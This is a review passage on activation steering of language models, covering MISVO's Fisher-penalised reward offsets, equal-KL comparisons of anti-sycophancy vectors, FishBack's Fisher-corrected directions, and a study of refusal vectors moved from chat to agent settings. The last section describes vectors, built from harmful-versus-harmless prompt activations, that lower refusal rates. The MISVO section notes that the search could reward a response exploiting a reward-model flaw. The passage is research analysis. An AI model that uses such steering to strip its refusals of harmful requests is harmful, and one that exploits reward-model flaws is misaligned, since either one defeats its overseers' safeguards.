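Cohen and colleagues come closer to PGS in this respect, because they calculate their correction once from a fixed batch of the original model's answers. For each token y, they average e^(r/τ)/π(y|o) over sampled positions, counting zero wherever another token appeared, and take the logarithm after adding a small constant. The corrected models outperformed the originals on mathematics and reasoning tests. Unlike PGS, the method divides by π(y|o), which gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones but makes the estimates for rare tokens noisier. A single calculation can therefore find a useful constant correction at the output, where no gradients are needed. These results don't establish how well one averaged gradient works at the earlier layers, where trained offsets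 are most effective.

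## Language-model experiments that measure KL

The trained offsets in the last section had no limit on the KL they could cause. Three other language-model studies limited or measured KL. None of them tested PGS, but they provide evidence on whether a Fisher matrix can keep KL low while a reward rises, whether equal KL makes directions comparable, and whether correcting the direction is worthwhile. A fourth study tested whether strengths set in chat still hold when the same model works as an agent.

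### A reward gradient with a Fisher penalty

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MISVO, which fits new offsets for every prompt. It adds them to the activation just before the final matrix W, which produces the logits. Each position in the response has its own offset u_t, whereas a PGS vector is the same at every position and for every prompt.

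All offsets start at zero. At each step, the model writes K responses with the current offsets, and a reward function scores them. The update at position t is

u_t ← u_t + η · ( g_t − λ · F_t · u_t )

with g_t the average over responses of (R − b) · Wᵀ(e − p)

Here p lists the token probabilities, and e has a 1 for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere, so Wᵀ(e − p) is the score gradient at this site. R is the reward for the whole response. The baseline b is the mean reward of the other K − 1 responses. This avoids the slight bias in PGS, which includes a decision's own return in the mean. The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that shrinks the offset most in directions with high curvature.

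At this site, the directional curvature u_tᵀF_t u_t is the variance of the changes that the offset makes to the token logits, weighted by the token probabilities. An offset that raises every logit equally has zero curvature, because it doesn't change the softmax output. Entesari and colleagues estimate F_t from the first K responses, which the model generates before any steering, and keep it fixed afterwards.

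The penalty is zero at the first update, so the first offset at each position differs from a PGS vector only in length. Later updates also change its direction. If g_t stayed constant, the updates would converge to F_t⁻¹g_t/λ, the Fisher-corrected direction that Poupart and colleagues left to future work. However, MISVO stops well before convergence in directions with low curvature. With λ = 1, η = 0.1 and 16 updates, the offset along a direction with curvature 5 reaches the corrected value of 0.2 times the gradient. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, it reaches only 1.6 times the gradient instead of 100 times. Stopping early therefore limits the noise that inverting F would amplify.

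### When the penalty matches the KL of a whole response

The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over text that the steered model writes. An offset at position t changes the KL at that position. It also changes which token the model writes there, so later offsets act on different text. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the response's KL is exactly the sum of one term for each of these two effects. MISVO leaves out the effect on later text. It also evaluates the Fisher matrix on the original model's text and probabilities instead of the steered model's.

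Their main theorem bounds the resulting error in the gradient. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and B the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Then

error ≤ B³ · ( 3‖u_t‖² + √V · ‖u_t‖ · Σ_{τ<t} ‖u_τ‖ + Σ_{τ>t} ‖u_τ‖² )

The first term of the error bound comes from using the original probabilities at position t, the second from using the original model's earlier text, and the third from ignoring the effect on later text. All three are quadratic in the offsets, while the penalty's gradient is linear, so halving every offset halves the gradient but divides the error bound by four. For a fixed response length and small enough offsets, the frozen Fisher term matches the gradient of the whole response's KL.

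The offsets have to be very small for the theorem to guarantee this. Suppose 512 offsets have the same length, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and z is the length of the largest change in the logits such an offset could cause. The error bound is smaller than the largest possible penalty gradient only if z is below about 0.002 at the first position and 0.000006 at the last. But a KL of 0.09 per token, roughly what MISVO causes, requires z to be at least 0.43. The bound covers the worst case, so the approximation may still work in practice, but only experiments can show whether it does.

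### Rewards and measured KL

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using a small reward model to score the responses. They compared MISVO with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also compared it with AISP, an earlier method that steers at the same site. AISP tries random perturbations of the activations and averages them, giving more weight to those that led to higher rewards.

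The table shows their most direct test of KL, which used 100 prompts and a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Each method generated 256 responses per prompt. The reward is for the best response found, while the KL is for the final steered policy.

| Method | Reward | Total length of the offsets | KL per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same updates without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
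| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | | |
| Penalty on an estimate of the KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the offsets' length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty reduced the KL by 71% compared with unpenalised steering, without lowering the reward. The unpenalised offsets were 1.4 times as long as the penalised ones, which should roughly double the KL under the quadratic approximation, but the KL was 3.4 times as high. The penalty must therefore have also moved the offsets into directions that change the output less.

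The differences in reward are less certain. Rewards varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.33, which is as large as MISVO's lead over AISP. A paired comparison could be more precise because all methods used the same prompts.

The table also doesn't show that a Fisher penalty is better than a penalty on length. It includes only one setting of each penalty, and the length penalty was so strong that it nearly prevented steering. A weaker length penalty might have earned more reward. The penalty on estimated KL did worse than MISVO on both measures, although it targets KL directly. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they had avoided this approach because sampling makes the gradient of a response's KL very noisy.

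Responses had at most 512 tokens, so a KL of 47.5 averages at least 0.09 per token, close to the budget of 0.1 per decision that Poupart and colleagues used. A KL of 47.5 is still a large change to a whole response. Choosing the best of 256 samples makes any response at most 256 times as likely, so its KL is at most ln 256, or about 5.5. This selection method reached a reward of 8.89, with far less KL than MISVO had at 9.60.

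The KL figures come from text that the original model wrote, so they don't cover the text that the steered model writes. This matters especially for MISVO, because an offset fitted to the fortieth token of some responses may be applied to a very different word in another.

A penalty also doesn't hold KL to a fixed budget, so the amount of KL depends on the reward. Under the quadratic approximation, the best offset for a gradient g and penalty weight λ has a KL of gᵀF⁻¹g/(2λ²), so doubling all rewards quadruples the KL. PGS uses a budget, so doubling the rewards doesn't change its offset. The standard deviation of MISVO's KL across prompts was 12.9, so some prompts received much stronger steering than others.

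Larger tests covered four models and added a second task, writing programs, in which the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The table shows means over three seeds. For AISP on the programming task, it shows the better of two settings.

| Task | Model | Best of N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (reward) | LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
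| | Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| | Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Programming (% of tests passed) | LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

MISVO had the highest mean in five of the seven rows and tied with best-of-N in another. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the search, chose the final response and scored it, so a response that exploited a flaw in the reward model would count as a success. Entesari and colleagues also measured repetition and similarity to the prompt. Both were close to the values for best-of-N, but these measures might not reveal such a flaw. The unit tests also guided and scored the search, although passing them is better evidence of a useful answer than a high reward-model score.

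The methods generated the same number of responses, but with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and best-of-256 took 24. Simple sampling could therefore have tried about twice as many responses in the time MISVO took.

### Comparing directions at equal KL

AISP's offsets were nearly eight times as long as MISVO's. Under the quadratic approximation, they would have caused about sixty times the KL if the curvature were the same, but they caused only six times as much. Length is therefore a poor measure for comparing how strongly two methods steer. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) gave every direction the same KL before comparing effects.

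They derive the reason from the same approximation that PGS uses for its strength. If s is a score of the behaviour and ε the KL, a small offset along v changes the score by about

√(2ε) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Suppose two vectors of the same length each raise the score by 1 per unit of strength, but the KL has a curvature of 1 along the first and 100 along the second. At equal strength, they look equally good, although the second causes a hundred times the KL. When each is scaled to a KL of 0.1, the first raises the score by 0.45 and the second by 0.045. Comparing vectors at equal KL therefore shows which one changes the behaviour more for a given disturbance to the output.

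Luo and colleagues applied this to a CAA vector that discourages sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The score was the gap between the logits of two possible answers, averaged over 128 questions. For each vector, they searched for a strength that gave a KL between 0.09 and 0.11 on unrelated neutral prompts, without looking at the sycophancy results. In a separate set of 12 fits, KL grew roughly with the square of the strength, as the PGS formula assumes, but the effect divided by the square root of the KL was not constant. Results at one KL therefore don't predict those at another.

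Luo and colleagues limit changes on text where the vector shouldn't matter, so their KL mainly measures side effects. A vector that barely affected neutral prompts could therefore receive a very large strength. PGS instead limits changes on the kind of observations used to fit the vector, so its budget also counts the changes the operator wants.

### Why random vectors are a weak control

Luo and colleagues compared the CAA vector with 960 others, 320 from each of three families. The first family consisted of random directions, and the second of random combinations of the eight directions along which activations varied most. For the third, they took the paired differences that are averaged to make the CAA vector, reversed the sign of each with probability one half, and averaged the results. If the labels "wanted" and "unwanted" mattered, this should have removed the direction that the differences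 had in common.

| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that beat CAA | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine above 0.5 to CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Most variable directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Reversed signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The CAA vector raised the score by 4.23. It passed against the first two families at their threshold of 0.01, but not against the third.

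In a space with about 5,000 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. The cosines between the random directions and the CAA vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A random control therefore tests only whether the vector outperforms directions that are almost perpendicular to it.

To see how much a direction needs in common with the CAA vector, Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 vectors by cosine:

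| Mean cosine with the CAA vector | Change in score | Share of CAA's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

A vector's effect closely followed its alignment, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in the family with reversed signs. But as alignment increased, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off, so a vector with a cosine of only 0.3 had nearly three quarters of the full effect. Such a vector would also easily beat most random directions, so beating them shows only that a vector points in a useful general direction, not that it isolates one concept. The correlation doesn't prove that alignment caused the effect, because the three families also differ in other ways.

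At a cosine of zero, the random family raised the score by 1.12 on average, more than a quarter of CAA's effect. Under the first-order formula, this average should be close to zero, because opposite random directions have opposite effects. Disturbing the model in almost any direction apparently made its answers look less sycophantic on this test. A comparison of CAA with only the unsteered model would have wrongly included this general effect in the effect of the CAA vector.

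Randomly reversing the signs of the paired differences did not remove the CAA direction because the differences had a lot in common. Averaging with random signs shrinks the shared part, but it shrinks everything else by a similar factor, and scaling the vector to a KL of 0.1 then enlarges it again. Using more pairs doesn't solve this. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the cosines had a standard deviation between 0.44 and 0.92. Luo and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the p-value of 0.016, but it makes the comparison narrower than a test against unrelated directions.

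In a test closer to PGS, Luo and colleagues mixed the gradient of the score with perpendicular noise to make vectors with a chosen cosine to the gradient, and again set the KL to about 0.1. The score rose by 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02, by 3.42 at 0.10 and by 4.27 at 0.20. The CAA vector, whose cosine with the gradient was 0.15, raised it by 4.23. A rough estimate of the gradient can therefore match a contrastive vector at equal KL, which is encouraging for small PGS batches. But the test didn't go above a cosine of 0.20, so it doesn't show how well the full gradient would do.

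The random vector in Poupart and colleagues' football comparison has the same limit, since a vector only loosely related to passing might also have beaten it.

### Mixed verdicts on one vector

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to protect the questions on which it did worst, as measured by the seventh-lowest change among the 128 questions. That change was −1.50, so at least seven questions moved substantially in the wrong direction. The CAA vector didn't pass this requirement against any of the three families. A large average effect or a small average KL can hide damage in a minority of cases. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how often this part of the test would detect a vector that did protect the worst cases.

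To check that a vector could pass the whole test, the researchers tried one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic text passed only in DeepSeek. All three passes depended on treating the signs as fair coin tosses, and none held up when they relaxed this assumption slightly.

On 1,024 new questions, the vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen still shifted the logit gap in the intended direction, but those for DeepSeek and Gemma-3-27B did not. None of the three showed a reliable gain in accuracy.

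Another experiment used 64 facts, each with one user who stated it correctly and one who got it wrong. A good vector should make the model correct the second user without contradicting the first. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek, each with two scoring methods. The correct answer's score rose in all four tests when the user was wrong, but it fell in three of them when the user was right. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model disagree with users whether they were right or wrong. Testing only with mistaken users would not have revealed this.

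Human raters then judged short free-form answers to the same questions. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17.2 percentage points, without lowering it for users who were right. In Qwen, which had the better forced-choice results, the gain was only 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the raters to meet the researchers' own standard. Equal KL makes the steering doses comparable, but the conclusion still depends heavily on which outcome is measured.

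### Correcting the direction with the Fisher matrix

Luo and colleagues compared effects at a fixed KL. Wang and colleagues tested FishBack by comparing the KL needed to produce a fixed effect. FishBack uses the Fisher matrix at the activation site, which they call the pullback metric, to choose both the direction and the strength. It computes a separate offset for each text and updates it over 30 steps.

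The behaviours were three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues chose texts where the model was about to write a verb in one of the relevant forms. They then steered the probability of the new form, relative to the old one, to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each target, they measured the side effect as the off-target KL, which is the KL among all tokens outside the verb pairs.

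The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to FishBack's. A value above 1 favours FishBack. For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack's procedure without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

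FishBack typically caused less off-target KL than each existing method. It caused less than CAA about 70% of the time in all three models. The last row is the most relevant to PGS because it compares FishBack with a version that starts from the same gradient but doesn't use the Fisher matrix to change its direction. Removing this correction increased the median off-target KL by 30% in GPT-2 Small, 79% in Llama and 145% in Qwen.

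The Qwen figure comes from only 165 of a possible 600 cases, because a case counts only if the procedure reaches the target both with and without the metric. Without the metric, it reached only 36% of targets at layer 6 and 23% at layer 18. The ratio could be quite different for the excluded cases, although the frequent failures without the metric suggest that the correction helped.

The Fisher matrix has to match the layer where the offset is applied. When Wang and colleagues used the final layer's matrix at earlier layers, off-target KL in GPT-2 Small and Qwen was 1.35 to 3.56 times as high as with the correct matrix. PGS avoids this problem because it takes its score gradients at the activation site.

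### Loss of the advantage in deep layers

The advantage largely disappeared at the deepest layer tested in each of the 8-billion-parameter models. The table counts comparisons with five existing methods and the version without the metric, across the three verb forms. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For the two larger models, it covers only the 50 main directions, so it isn't comparable with the figure for GPT-2 Small.

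| Model | Layer | Comparisons that significantly favour FishBack | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 95,000,000 |
| | 6 | 14 of 16 | 71,000,000 |
| | 9 | 16 of 18 | 50,000,000 |
| | 11 | 18 of 18 | 49,000,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 12,000 |
| | 16 | 10 of 18 | 4,000 |
| | 24 | 1 of 18 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 120,000 |
| | 18 | 18 of 18 | 18,000 |
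| | 27 | 2 of 18 | 2,900 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the more even curvature of deep layers. If every direction causes the same KL, correcting the direction gains nothing. This fits Qwen, but it doesn't explain Llama, where the advantage nearly vanishes between layers 16 and 24 while the condition number stays almost the same. The condition number is also a poor predictor of the size of the gain. In theory, the correction could reduce the KL by a factor of up to a quarter of the condition number, or about 3,000 at Llama's layer 8. The measured median over layers 8 and 16 was 1.79.

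The way FishBack applies its correction may account for part of the loss. The exact corrected direction can be nearly perpendicular to the plain gradient, so reaching the target along it takes very long steps. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the cosine between the applied direction and the plain gradient at 0.5 in the larger models. At the deepest layers, the exact direction had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.87 in Qwen. Lowering the cosine to 0.5 makes the part of the offset perpendicular to the plain gradient larger than the formula requires, by a factor of about 2.5 in Llama and 3 in Qwen. Under the quadratic approximation, a perpendicular part more than twice the right size causes more KL than no correction at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gives a factor of about 2 at the middle layers, where the correction still helped.

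These results support trying the Fisher correction in PGS, but they come from an easier problem. FishBack calculates the matrix for each text, and the tokens to promote are known exactly. PGS would have to average the matrix over many observations and apply its inverse to a gradient estimated from rewards, which can amplify noise. FishBack also recalculates its direction as the activation moves, while PGS takes a single step.

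### Using chat strengths in agents

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, studied what happens when an operator sets a vector's strength on one kind of text and then uses it on another. The vectors made language models more or less likely to refuse requests, and came from the difference between activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Each model received the same requests either in an ordinary chat or as an agent in the ReAct format, in which it alternates written reasoning with tool calls.

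The first version of the study compared the size of the steering effect in the chat and agent settings, averaged over a few strengths. For vectors that reduce refusals, the agent effect was 2.00 times the chat effect in Gemma-2-9B but 0.43 times in Yi-1.5-9B. In the three models Pinto checked, the vector was still present in the agent setting, with activations in later layers moving along it 83% to 116% as much as in chat.

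A revised version shows that such ratios can mislead because they depend on the steering strengths used to calculate them. Suppose steering changes half of a model's answers at a strength of 10 in chat and 9 in the agent setting, but the effect rises more steeply in the agent setting. At a strength of 6, it might change 21% of answers in chat and 5% in the agent setting, while at 10 it might change 50% and 73%. The same vector would then look weaker in the agent setting at a strength of 6 and stronger at 10.

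The revised study therefore compares the steering strengths that produce half the full effect. Five combinations of model and behaviour initially passed its checks. In four of them, the agent needed less strength than the chat model, but in the fifth, from Llama-3.1-8B, it needed about 21% more. A single correction factor for moving from chat to agents would thus adjust the strength in the wrong direction for some models.

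Simple explanations also failed. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five cases, so the same offset was relatively larger there. That should have lowered the half-effect strength in every case, but Llama needed more strength as an agent. Each unit of strength also moved Llama's activations 19% further in the agent setting, which makes this result harder to explain. Pinto then used measurements from the earlier models to predict that Gemma-3-12B would need more strength as an agent, but it clearly needed less.

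Only Llama provides evidence that the shift can go in either direction. Under a stricter rule for choosing which strengths to include, the 95% interval for Llama's shift runs from −0.03 to 1.59, which just includes zero. The study's checks also made increases in the required strength harder to observe than decreases, so finding four decreases out of five doesn't show how common each direction is.

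An operator who moves a PGS vector from chat to agents should therefore run the KL formula again on agent transcripts. Pinto compared strengths and behaviour rather than KL, so the study doesn't show whether equal KL would produce equal effects in the two settings.
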